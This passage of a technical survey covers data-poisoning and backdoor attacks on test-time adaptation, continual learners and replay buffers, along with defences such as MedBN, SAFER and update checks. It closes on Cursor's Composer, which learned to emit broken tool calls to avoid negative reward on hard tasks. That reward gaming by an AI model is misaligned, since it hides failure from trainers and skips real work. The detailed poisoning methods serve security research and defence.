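Against Tent, the attacker makes the surrogate as uncertain as possible about each image. After 40 batches of such images, the target's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on foggy images and 15.2 points lower on low-contrast images. When each input had only a 20% chance of being poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of distortion.

A method called DUA was easier to attack. It stores running averages of μ and σ² and updates them after each image, which it first expands into a small batch of altered copies. It uses the network monitor's update rule, but with a learning rate that falls as images arrive. For the t-th image, the rate is

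η = 0.1 × 0.94^t + 0.005

The attacker needs no surrogate model, since photographs with random noise added are enough. Ten of them reduced a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs in 100 categories from 76.2% to 41.8%. By the formula, ten noisy images make up about 55% of the stored statistics if they are the first the model receives, which explains why so few sufficed. After a few hundred clean images, η is close to 0.005, and ten noisy images would account for only 5%.

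An attacker can still send more, and 500 noisy images would account for 92%. But clean images can similarly displace the attacker's. When Cong and colleagues sent 500 clean images followed by 500 poisoned ones, accuracy on blurred photographs was 44.4%. In the opposite order it was 66.2%, about the normal level. The other methods they tested also tended to recover with enough clean data. This resembles the effect of legitimate traffic on Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector, and it means the attacker has to keep sending poisoned data to sustain the damage.

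Adaptation can be vulnerable even without batch normalisation. The researchers also attacked test-time training, in which a network is trained to predict how far an image has been rotated, a task that needs no human labels. Their version normalised each image separately, so it had no shared batch statistics, but it updated all the weights that extract features. After 50 poisoned images, accuracy on blurred photographs was 31%, compared with 62% for the same network without adaptation.

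### A more realistic attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such studies may exaggerate the danger. The attack by Wu and colleagues needs access to the model's current weights and other users' images, which a cloud service does not normally give its customers. Cong and colleagues assume neither kind of access, but in their main test all the poisoned data arrives before any honest data. On a busy service, other users' inputs would also be updating the model throughout the attack.

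Su and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker has the model's original weights, which are often public, but not the adapted ones. The attacker keeps a surrogate up to date by training it to reproduce the service's outputs on the attacker's own images. The table shows error rates on honest CIFAR-10-C images, in per cent, when poisoned batches are evenly spaced among honest ones. The researchers adapted the two older attacks to this protocol, and the last column gives results for the more damaging of their own two attacks.

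| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Su and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%, so CoTTA and ROID still did far better under attack than a frozen model, while Tent did much worse. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate rose the most, from 63.5% to 78.0%, but every method still beat the frozen model's 82.1%.

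The new attacks work better because they target the learning process. One makes the model spread its probability evenly over all the wrong categories, which produces large, misleading updates in methods that accept uncertain predictions. The other makes the model confident in a wrong category to get past methods that skip uncertain images. It also varies the wrong category, because some methods give less weight to categories that appear too often.

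Both attacks keep the poisoned images similar to clean ones in the network's intermediate layers, so that what the model wrongly learns from them also affects its predictions on benign images. Without this constraint, the confident attack barely affected Tent, whose error rate was 20.2%, compared with 54.1% with the constraint. Keeping the adapted weights secret helped only a little. Against EATA, the confident attack caused an error rate of 45.2% when it used the surrogate and 52.3% when it used the real weights.

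The protocol assumes a realistic level of attacker knowledge but gives the attacker a lot of control over the data. Half of all the data are poisoned, and each pixel may change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, almost ten times the 8/255 limit that Wu and colleagues tested. The results do not show how much damage an attacker could do by poisoning only 1% of the data.

The protocol may also understate the attack by Wu and colleagues, which works mainly through the statistics of a shared batch. Because the protocol uses separate batches, the attack's small effect here is little evidence of how well it would work against a service that mixes different users' images in one batch.

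### Attacks that wait for a trigger

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tests an attacker who has the model's original weights but does not know the adapted weights, the adaptation method or the other images. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen label to any image with a certain trigger, such as a patch stuck on an object, while other predictions stay normal.

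To prepare, the attacker repeatedly splits their own images into three random groups to imitate a mixed batch. One group carries the trigger, another carries the changes the attacker is optimising, and the third stands in for honest users' images. The attacker adjusts the changes so that the triggered images get the chosen label and the predictions for the third group stay the same.

These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Adding them together gave a success rate of 38% on CIFAR-10-C, but prioritising the chosen label raised it to 91%. Across all five adaptation methods and two types of trigger, success ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C and from 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attacker's images in the batch, the trigger alone produced the chosen label in less than 4% of cases.

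So a shared batch is not safe even when the attacker can't see the weights or the other users' images. The attack requires more coordination than the one by Wu and colleagues, because someone has to put the trigger in the victim's image and get the attacker's images into the same batch. It is also hard to notice because it hardly changes the overall mix of predicted labels, whereas earlier attacks on a whole category cause a visible surge in one label.

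Related risks exist when devices adapt separately. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes poisoning in federated systems whose devices personalise a common model at test time.

### Protecting the batch statistics

Wu and colleagues tried mixing the statistics of the current batch with those stored during training, which an attacker at test time cannot change:

μ = τ × training mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

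They mixed the variances in the same way. If the stored mean and standard deviation in the earlier example are 0 and 1, then with τ = 0.6 the ten malicious activations move the mean to 0.4 instead of 1, and 34% of the honest activations stay positive instead of 16%. But the mean also moves only 40% of the way when the data really do shift. An attacker who can produce activations of 50 instead of 20 would push the mean back up to 1, so mixing alone does not cap the damage.

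In their tests on ImageNet-C, accuracy without an attack fell only when τ exceeded 0.6. They also used training statistics alone in the last few layers, where the attack distorted the batch statistics most. Together, these changes cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images from 100% to about 50%, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

Another of their defences starts from an adversarially trained network, which has learned from deliberately perturbed images and so reacts less to small changes. This reduced the success rate of attacks with eight malicious images by about 80 percentage points, but attacks with 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Combining this network with τ = 0.6 lowered the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images to about 20%.

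Cong and colleagues also found that adversarial training prevented the damage from their poison, but it lowered normal accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

*MedBN*, by Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), replaces the mean of the batch with its median. The layer then uses

centre = median of z
spread² = average of (z − centre)²

In the earlier example, the median moves by only about 0.07, because ten extreme values shift the middle of the ranking by a few places. The paper proves that an attacker with less than half of the values cannot move the median arbitrarily far, whereas a single value can move a mean by any amount. The greatest possible shift in the median grows with the attacker's share. For honest values on a bell curve, it is 0.07 standard deviations when the attacker controls 5% of the values, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%.

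The proof covers the centre but not the spread, which is still computed as an average and so is sensitive to extreme values. In the example, the spread rises to about 4.6, so an honest activation of 1 becomes 0.2. If the malicious activations were 200 instead of 20, the same honest activation would become 0.02, and the layer would erase most of the difference between honest images. Using the median for the spread too would prevent this, because the median absolute deviation would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72. Park and colleagues tried this and found that it defended well but substantially reduced accuracy, so they kept the average.

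Their experiments use the targeted attack by Wu and colleagues, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 for CIFAR-10-C and 20 for ImageNet-C. The table shows the attack's success rate:

| How the layers get their statistics | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Current batch only | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Mixture with training statistics, as in Wu and colleagues | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| Running average, 80% old and 20% new | 18.2% | 11.0% |
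| Median-based (MedBN) | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| MedBN with the running average | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Using the median raises error slightly when there is no attack, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. It helps less against attacks meant to raise the overall error rate on CIFAR-10-C, where error under attack reached 31.0% with ordinary batch statistics and 22.3% with MedBN. The targeted attack also succeeded more often as the attacker's share of the batch grew, reaching 38% of trials when 40% of the batch was malicious.

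The near-zero attack success rates on ImageNet-C may overstate the protection MedBN provides. Attackers normally improve malicious images by following gradients, but with MedBN these are often zero because a small change to most values does not move the median. Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this problem by preparing their images on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation, and their attack then succeeded against MedBN about 80% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, since the victim's image carries a trigger in one test and is unaltered in the other, but the second result shows that MedBN can fail against attackers who do not optimise through the median.

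### Protecting the gradient steps

A defence that protects μ and σ does not stop an attacker from teaching the model wrong answers through its gradient updates. Su and colleagues started with simple entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added defences one at a time. The table gives the error rate on honest images, in per cent, for their two attacks:

| Defences in use | Confident wrong answers | Uncertain wrong answers |
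|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also require the same answer on altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also learn from a slowly changing copy of the model | 20.2 | 19.8 |

With all three defences, the attacks barely raised the error rate above Tent's 19.7% without an attack. Randomly restoring some of the original weights also helped on its own, but gave no further benefit when combined with the other three.

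Later attacks weaken two of these defences. Skipping uncertain images does not help if the model is confident about the poisoned ones. Park and colleagues found that malicious images still made up at least 15% of what remained after filtering, compared with 20% before. Nguyen and Nguyen designed malicious images with even lower entropy than benign ones, and entropy filters did not stop them.

The slowly changing copy worked better at first. Against CoTTA, which uses one, the attack succeeded in only about 13% of cases. Adding simple blurs, crops and flips to the malicious images raised the success rate to about 41%, even though the attack was not optimised against CoTTA. The slow copy still provides some protection, but it did well in earlier tests partly because the attacks did not account for it.

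Another approach combines predictions from several versions of each image. SAFER, the method in Koziak and Guo's *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), makes four copies of each image and blurs or otherwise transforms each copy. It compares the features that the network extracts from the original and the copies, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions. Tent then learns from this average.

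They tested it on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, some of which an attacker had altered by up to 8/255 using a surrogate. Accuracy, in per cent, depends on the share of attacked images:

| Method | No attack | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

These figures include accuracy on the attacked images, so they combine evasion with poisoning. If attacked images did no harm to the others, Tent's accuracy with half the images attacked should be roughly the average of its accuracy with none attacked and with all attacked, or 56.6%. The actual figure is only 3.5 points lower, which suggests that most of the loss came from errors on the attacked images themselves. A frozen network averaged 37.6% when all images were attacked, about 10 points more than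 Tent, so learning from attacked images did lower accuracy further.

This mixture of effects may also explain why JPEG compression works so well here but did not stop the poison used by Cong and colleagues. Compression can remove enough of a perturbation to correct the prediction for the attacked image without making that image safe to learn from. The two studies also used different adaptation methods, and Cong and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large.

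MedBN did not improve Tent's average accuracy when every image was attacked. This does not contradict its earlier results, since the median cannot help when the batch contains no clean images. The attacker in these tests did not know that SAFER was in use. SAFER's protection collapsed when Koziak and Guo designed an attack that took its random transformations into account.

### Vision-language models

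Recent work on test-time adaptation also covers vision-language models such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". Many methods adjust the numbers that represent the text rather than the network's weights, a technique called prompt tuning. Security research on these methods has so far concentrated on evasion. *R-TPT* (2025) tunes the text to lower the entropy of predictions on altered copies of a possibly attacked image. *TAME* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model fully and perturbs test images before the model sees them. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) uses the model's attention to find the meaningful parts of an image and avoid destroying them when making altered copies.

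Good results against such attacks do not show that a model can learn safely from poisoned images. When a system tunes a new prompt for each image and then discards it, one user's image cannot affect the prediction for another's through the prompt. But if the system keeps the prompt to save time or accumulate knowledge, a malicious image can influence later predictions, much as it can through Tent's γ and β.

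## Learning one task after another: poisoned tasks and stored examples

Some systems learn from a series of datasets, called tasks, that arrive one after another. A malware detector, for example, might receive new samples each time a new family of malware appears. Training on each task alone would make the model lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so these learners either penalise changes to the weights or keep a replay buffer of old examples. Both methods carry information from one task to the next, including the effects of any poisoned data.

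### What a penalty on weight changes does

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the penalised update as

θ(t) = the θ that minimises L(θ) + ½ (θ − θ(t−1))ᵀ H(t) (θ − θ(t−1))

Here L is the average loss on the data of task t, and θ(t−1) is the model after the previous task. The matrix H(t) controls how strongly the learner resists each change to the weights. In the simplest case it contains one number per weight. Zero lets the weight change freely, and a very large number freezes it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method, sets these numbers according to how much earlier tasks depended on each weight.

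In the earlier linear example, a temporary quirk moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). If H is 0.01 for the first weight and 100 for the second, the weights move to about (1.99, 0) instead, and the error on the unseen input (0, 1) almost disappears. But this requires identifying in advance which weight to protect.

For the network monitor, H is a single number. If the requests in task t average y(t), the update is

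θ(t) = [y(t) + Hθ(t−1)]/(1 + H)

With H = 9, this is a running average with a learning rate of 0.1. If H starts at zero and grows by one with each task, the estimate is the plain average of all tasks so far. EWC behaves roughly this way in this case.

### Which attacks prevent convergence

Hu and Duan ask whether the model's excess risk falls to zero as the number of tasks T grows. Excess risk is the model's expected loss on honest data minus that of the best fixed model. The attacker knows the current model and the current dataset. Attacks differ in three ways:

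- **Frequency.** The attacker poisons either a constant share of all tasks or a fixed number, however long the learner runs.
- **Size.** The expected squared size of the changes to a poisoned task is at most M. Hu and Duan call an attack unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Shift.** The changes either move the average of the data or are random noise with an average of zero.

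| Poisoned tasks | Size | Average shifted? | Result for penalised learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, with a check on consecutive updates |
| Constant share | Bounded | No | Convergence, faster with an adapted penalty |

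The first two rows show the paper's Theorem 3.1. It holds even if all honest tasks come from the same distribution, which should be the easiest case. The proof uses a learner with a single parameter, like the network monitor.

Suppose honest requests average 10 kilobytes and an attacker adds 2 kilobytes to every request in every task. With H = 9 and a starting estimate of zero, the monitor's expected estimate after 50 tasks is 9.95 without the attack and 11.94 with it. A larger H would slow both the attack and the correction of the initial error. If the penalties are so strong that part of this error remains forever, the learner fails even without an attack. With any weaker penalties, the error vanishes and the estimate under attack converges to 12.

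A different attack adds unbounded noise. The final estimate is a weighted average of all tasks, and noise does the least harm when every task has the same weight. In that case, noise with variance M leaves an error with variance M/T after T tasks. If M is 100, the error variance is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000, but an attacker who can raise M to 10,000 keeps it at 1 even after 10,000 tasks. Capping incoming values prevents this attack but not the shift, because shifted values can look normal.

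The theorem does not imply unlimited harm. If the attacker shifts a random share ν of tasks by Δ, the same algebra gives an average error of νΔ, which matches Bose and colleagues' limit at low learning rates.

### Telling an attack from a real change

Hu and Duan attribute the failure under shifted attacks to the fact that malicious data can look exactly like a genuine change, a problem the intrusion detector also had. No choice of H can be right in both cases. If the attacker poisons only a minority of tasks, comparing tasks with each other could help the learner, but only if the unpoisoned tasks are similar.

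Systems built for changing data often use a drift detector, which signals when incoming data no longer match the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most of these detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model. But an attacker's changes to the data depend on that model, and the attacker can also manipulate the detector.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two ways to exploit this. Poisoned data can resemble a new pattern, which may lead the operator to waste scarce labelling effort on them. An attacker can also send data that contradict a genuine change while it is happening. If honest requests grow from 10 to 12 kilobytes, an attacker with 20% of the traffic can keep the overall average at 10 by sending requests of 2 kilobytes. A detector that tracked only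 the average would report no change, and the monitor would not adapt.

### Comparing consecutive updates

If attacks are rare, a learner can try to detect and reject poisoned tasks, but the size of an update is an unreliable signal. Suppose earlier attacks have pushed the monitor's estimate to 20 while honest requests still average 10. With H = 9, the next honest task lowers the estimate by 1. A malicious task averaging 20 would also change a correct estimate of 10 by 1, raising it to 11.

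Hu and Duan therefore combine two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of the model before them. Let u(t) be the change θ(t) − θ(t−1). For the monitor with a constant learning rate η, their score reduces to

d(t) = |u(t) − (1 − η)u(t−1)|/η = |y(t) − y(t−1)|

The score is the difference between the averages of the two tasks, whatever the estimate was beforehand. Two honest tasks change the bad estimate of 20 by −1 and −0.9, which gives a score of zero. An honest task followed by a malicious one averaging 20 gives a score of 10. The learner cannot tell from a high score which of the two tasks is malicious, so it restores the model it had before both updates.

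The score cannot distinguish poisoned tasks from a genuine change. If honest requests suddenly double in size, the score is also 10, and the learner discards two good tasks. If the average then stays at 20, later tasks are consistent with each other, and the learner follows them whether the change is genuine or malicious.

The convergence proof excludes both situations. It covers linear regression in which all honest tasks share one true model and each weight appears in a constant share of tasks. The attacker may change only labels, poisons K tasks and does not know the inputs of the next task. The expected squared error is then at most of the order of

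K²/(εT)

where ε is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm. Five poisoned tasks can therefore cause up to 25 times as much error as one, but ten times as many tasks reduce the error tenfold. If K grew in proportion to √T, the bound would no longer shrink. For noise without extreme values, a tighter alarm threshold allows more poisoned tasks, as long as their share of the total still falls to zero.

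Hu and Duan tested the check on undistorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly divided each dataset into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of them. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear layer on the output of a frozen network, and the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that describe an image. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. The check raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. It detected all the attacks on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

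These conditions were favourable because random tasks from one dataset contain no genuine change that could cause a false alarm, and the attacker did not try to keep the score low. The exact score also requires storing about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or 3 trillion for a million weights. The CIFAR-10 test used an approximation that needs far fewer.

### Penalising exposed directions

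When an attacker adds noise to every task, the learner can't reject the poisoned tasks without rejecting everything, but it can use H to make itself less sensitive to the noise. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the new task contains 100 examples that depend only on the first weight and one that depends only on the second. Each weight starts with an expected squared error of 1, and honest labels have a noise variance of 1. The attacker can add label noise with a total variance of M = 10.

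If an update moves a weight a fraction s of the way towards the value that g examples suggest, noise concentrated on those examples adds up to

M × s²/g

to the expected squared error. Without an attacker, the best update moves the first weight 99% of the way and the second 50%. Noise on the first weight's examples then adds only 0.1, but noise on the single example for the second adds 2.5, so the attacker will choose the second.

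Hu and Duan derive the penalty that minimises the error under the worst such attack. It strengthens the penalty on the most exposed weights until the attacker gains equally from attacking any of them. In this example, the second weight now moves only about 10% of the way, and the first 97%. The table shows the total expected squared error after the update:

| Penalty | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
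| Best for clean data | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| Hu and Duan's | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The defence makes the model learn less from scarce evidence, so the model is slower to learn anything that only a few examples show. In a real model, the exposed directions are usually combinations of weights.

The paper's proof of faster convergence covers a special case of linear regression in which the set of exposed directions stays the same. With a fixed M, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T under both EWC and the new penalty, so the new penalty improves the constant but not the rate. EWC's bound depends on the single most exposed direction, whereas the new penalty's bound depends on an average over all the directions it protects. In 500 simulations with eight weights and ten tasks, the error fell faster with the new penalty than with EWC. The new penalty also reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the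 attacker added noise to every task.

### One task of blurred images

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied a much weaker attacker in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. This attacker can change the images in one task but cannot see the model or any other task. It applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leaves the labels correct.

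The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two categories each and blurred images in the third. They trained a network with learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. For comparison, they also trained a network on all the data at once. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training, in per cent:

| Training | Blurred categories | First two tasks | Third task | Last two tasks |
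|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| | Both | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| | One | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| One task at a time | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| | Both | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| | One | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

When the network trained on all the data together, the attack reduced accuracy only on the poisoned categories. When it learned one task at a time, blurring a single category reduced accuracy on earlier and later tasks by 14 to 19 percentage points. Blurring one category did more harm than blurring both, probably because the network learned to tell the two apart by blur instead of by content. It then almost never predicted the category with blurred training images and wrongly assigned many other images to the sharp one.

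Results varied by dataset. On a collection of larger images with 20 categories per task, blurring all of them reduced overall accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 6.2 for blurring half. Using five different corruptions in one task was generally less effective than using one.

The attacker needs to alter most of the images in the affected categories. In a CIFAR-100 test with ten categories per poisoned task, blurring every image in five of those categories did much more damage than blurring 80% of the images in the same five. The five categories made up half of one task but only 5% of the whole dataset.

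Raising the strength of the LwF penalty from 1 to 10 reduced the loss the attack caused on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4, but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old knowledge, so the attack may have more to destroy.

Validation data would not have revealed the attack, because a learner usually sets aside part of each new task for validation, and in a poisoned task those images are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares the network before and after each task. Their algorithm measures how much each layer's average output changes on the task's images, although they describe it in terms of task vectors, which are differences in weights. It adds up these changes from layer to layer and flags the task if the total grows faster than it did for a clean task early in the sequence. The learner then restores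 the weights from before the flagged task.

The detector caught 80% of tasks with all categories blurred and 60% of those with half blurred when the threshold was the highest value from repeated runs on the clean task. A slightly lower threshold raised these figures to 85% and 70%, with false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks. Hu and Duan's check caught every attack, but their tasks were all samples of the same categories. In this test, each task introduced new categories, so even clean tasks changed the network considerably, which is closer to the problem a real detector faces.

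### When the replay buffer is clean

A buffer of clean examples can confine the damage to the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues gave a network 2,000 stored images and blurred the images in both categories of the third CIFAR-10 task. Accuracy on that task fell from 74.8% to zero, but accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. The stored images made training more like learning all tasks at once. The researchers call this protection unrealistic because their attacker poisons only one task and every example stored before it is guaranteed to be clean.

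False labels can do more harm than blurred images. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, tested an attack that gives all the images in one task the label of a category the model has yet to learn. For example, the model learns handwritten twos as nines before it sees any real nines. The later task is clean, but its images conflict with what the model has already learned about that label.

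The researchers tested this attack on iCaRL, a method that stores representative images of each category and classifies new images by their similarity to the stored ones. Accuracy on the later digit fell in all 36 combinations of poisoned and later digit, by up to 62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack also reduced accuracy for iCaRL and another replay method in all but one category. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was 40 percentage points, for a network that adds new layers for each task and freezes the old ones.

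The attacker in these tests relabelled the entire task, which a person looking at a few images would notice. Kluss and Bunzel also slightly changed the pixels in an earlier task's images, but the effects on the next task were inconsistent, and accuracy on that task sometimes rose.

### When the attacker corrupts the buffer

A poisoned example in a replay buffer can affect every later update. Suppose a task contains 1,000 poisoned examples, the buffer keeps 50 of them, and the learner goes through its data ten times per task. The model trains on poisoned examples 10,000 times during the original task and 500 times during each later one. After 20 more tasks, it has trained on the stored examples another 10,000 times, as many as in the original attack.

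*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an intrusion detector. The detector learned eight types of network traffic, two in each of four stages, and normal traffic appeared only in the first. The buffer kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the records of each type. The attacker could edit the buffer but could not access the model.

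One attack gave every stored record a random wrong label each time the learner rebuilt the buffer. Even with the 1% buffer, which held about 6,800 records by the last stage, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Larger buffers gave nearly the same result. The two types of traffic in the last stage make up 0.52% of the test data, so the detector probably recognised little beyond those two types.

So few records could do this because they were the only examples of old traffic in later updates, and no correctly labeled examples counteracted them. In a real network, normal traffic would keep arriving and would counteract some of the false labels. The researchers tested learning without attacks under those conditions, but did not test the attacks.

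The other attack was a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only on inputs with a certain trigger. The attacker changed the timing values of some stored records and labelled those records normal traffic. Someone who controls how fast packets are sent could later reproduce that timing in a real attack. Accuracy was still 99.92% with the 1% buffer and 97.76% with the 10% buffer.

The researchers estimated the backdoor's success rate in nine cases by comparing errors in the poisoned and clean models. Six estimates were between 95% and 100%. The other three exceeded 100% because the method also counted unrelated errors or the effects of earlier attacks. Macro-F1, which weights every traffic type equally, fell more clearly than accuracy. It dropped from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest buffer and to 0.893 with the largest.

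An attacker who can only send data has less power than one who can edit the stored examples. If a buffer picks examples at random, an attacker who sends 5% of the incoming data gets about 5% of the buffer on average. The risk is greater when a buffer reserves a fixed number of places for each category, because an attacker who supplies most of the examples of a rare category gets most of its places.

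### Penalties and buffers as targets

Whether iCaRL or EWC is more vulnerable depends on the attack. When Hu and Duan poisoned ten of 100 tasks with shifted data, iCaRL resisted better than EWC without the check, because its stored images were mostly clean and offset the effect of the poisoned data. But iCaRL did much worse than EWC when the attacker added noise to every task. It had no penalty to limit the model's response in sensitive directions, and many of its stored examples would have come from poisoned tasks.

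A fair comparison also has to include ordinary forgetting. In the intrusion detector of Ariffin and colleagues, accuracy without any attack was 3.2% with EWC, 7.0% with LwF and 99.5% with a 1% replay buffer. EWC and LwF did much better when normal traffic appeared in every stage, but they still missed many attacks. A penalised learner has no buffer to corrupt, but it may still forget too much to be useful.

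The two methods also retain poison differently, because a growing penalty protects a poisoned task just as it protects clean ones. In the network monitor, suppose an attacker shifts the tenth task by 100 kilobytes. If H grows by one with each task, as it roughly does under EWC, the estimate is off by 10 kilobytes right after the poisoned task and by 1 kilobyte after task 100. If H is fixed at 9, the error also starts at 10 kilobytes but falls below 0.001 kilobytes by then.

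An operator can inspect a replay buffer and delete suspicious examples, although this does not remove what the model has already learned from them. A penalised learner keeps only its weights and H, which combine the effects of all past tasks. Without a copy of both saved before the attack, the operator usually cannot separate the poisoned task's effects from the rest.

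## Language models that learn from their users

Language models can learn from users who never label training data. Developers can reward a model in training based on whether users keep or delete the code it writes, how they rate its answers, and whether they complain in their next message. These rewards measure users' reactions, which may not reflect whether an answer was good. They also let every user slightly influence how the model behaves for everyone else.

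### A coding model retrained every five hours

In March 2026 the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it retrains Composer, a model that writes and edits code, while people are using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, lay out a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work.
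2. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The next cycle then collects reactions to the new checkpoint. The update in the third step is a form of reinforcement learning, which in its basic version follows the gradient

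∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the situation (the user's code and request), and a is the model's response. R is the reward for that response, and π(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives it in situation s. A positive reward raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it.

The average E has to be taken over responses from the model being updated, so the data go slightly stale as soon as the weights change. Cursor tries to finish each cycle quickly for this reason. Jackson and colleagues add that training on stale data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data may also reduce forgetting, since the studies described earlier found that models forget less when they train on their own responses.

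Learning from real users also has drawbacks that simulation avoids. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, said that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a real request produces only one. If the user is unhappy with it, the trainer can't tell a poor answer to an easy request from a decent answer to a very hard one. This makes the signal noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Bad outputs also reach people who are trying to work, so Cursor trains the model in simulation until it is good enough to release.

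Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and comparing them with others. The model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to the user reactions the model trains on, so they partly show that the update rule worked as intended.

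SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind the product in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build.

### How training exploits gaps in the reward

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

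0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 40% this is 0.15, so the model does better by showing the suggestion, while at p = 10% it is −0.15 and the model does better by showing nothing. Training therefore pushes the model towards showing suggestions only when p is above 25%, without a separate predictor of acceptance.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

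Tab's developers set the reward for making no suggestion to zero because they wanted the model to have an option to do nothing. Cursor gave Composer a similar option by accident. Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. A discarded example contributes nothing to the gradient, which has the same effect as a reward of zero.

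Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a broken tool call. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is lower than the reward for a broken call. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call has a reward of −1, a real attempt has the higher expected reward.

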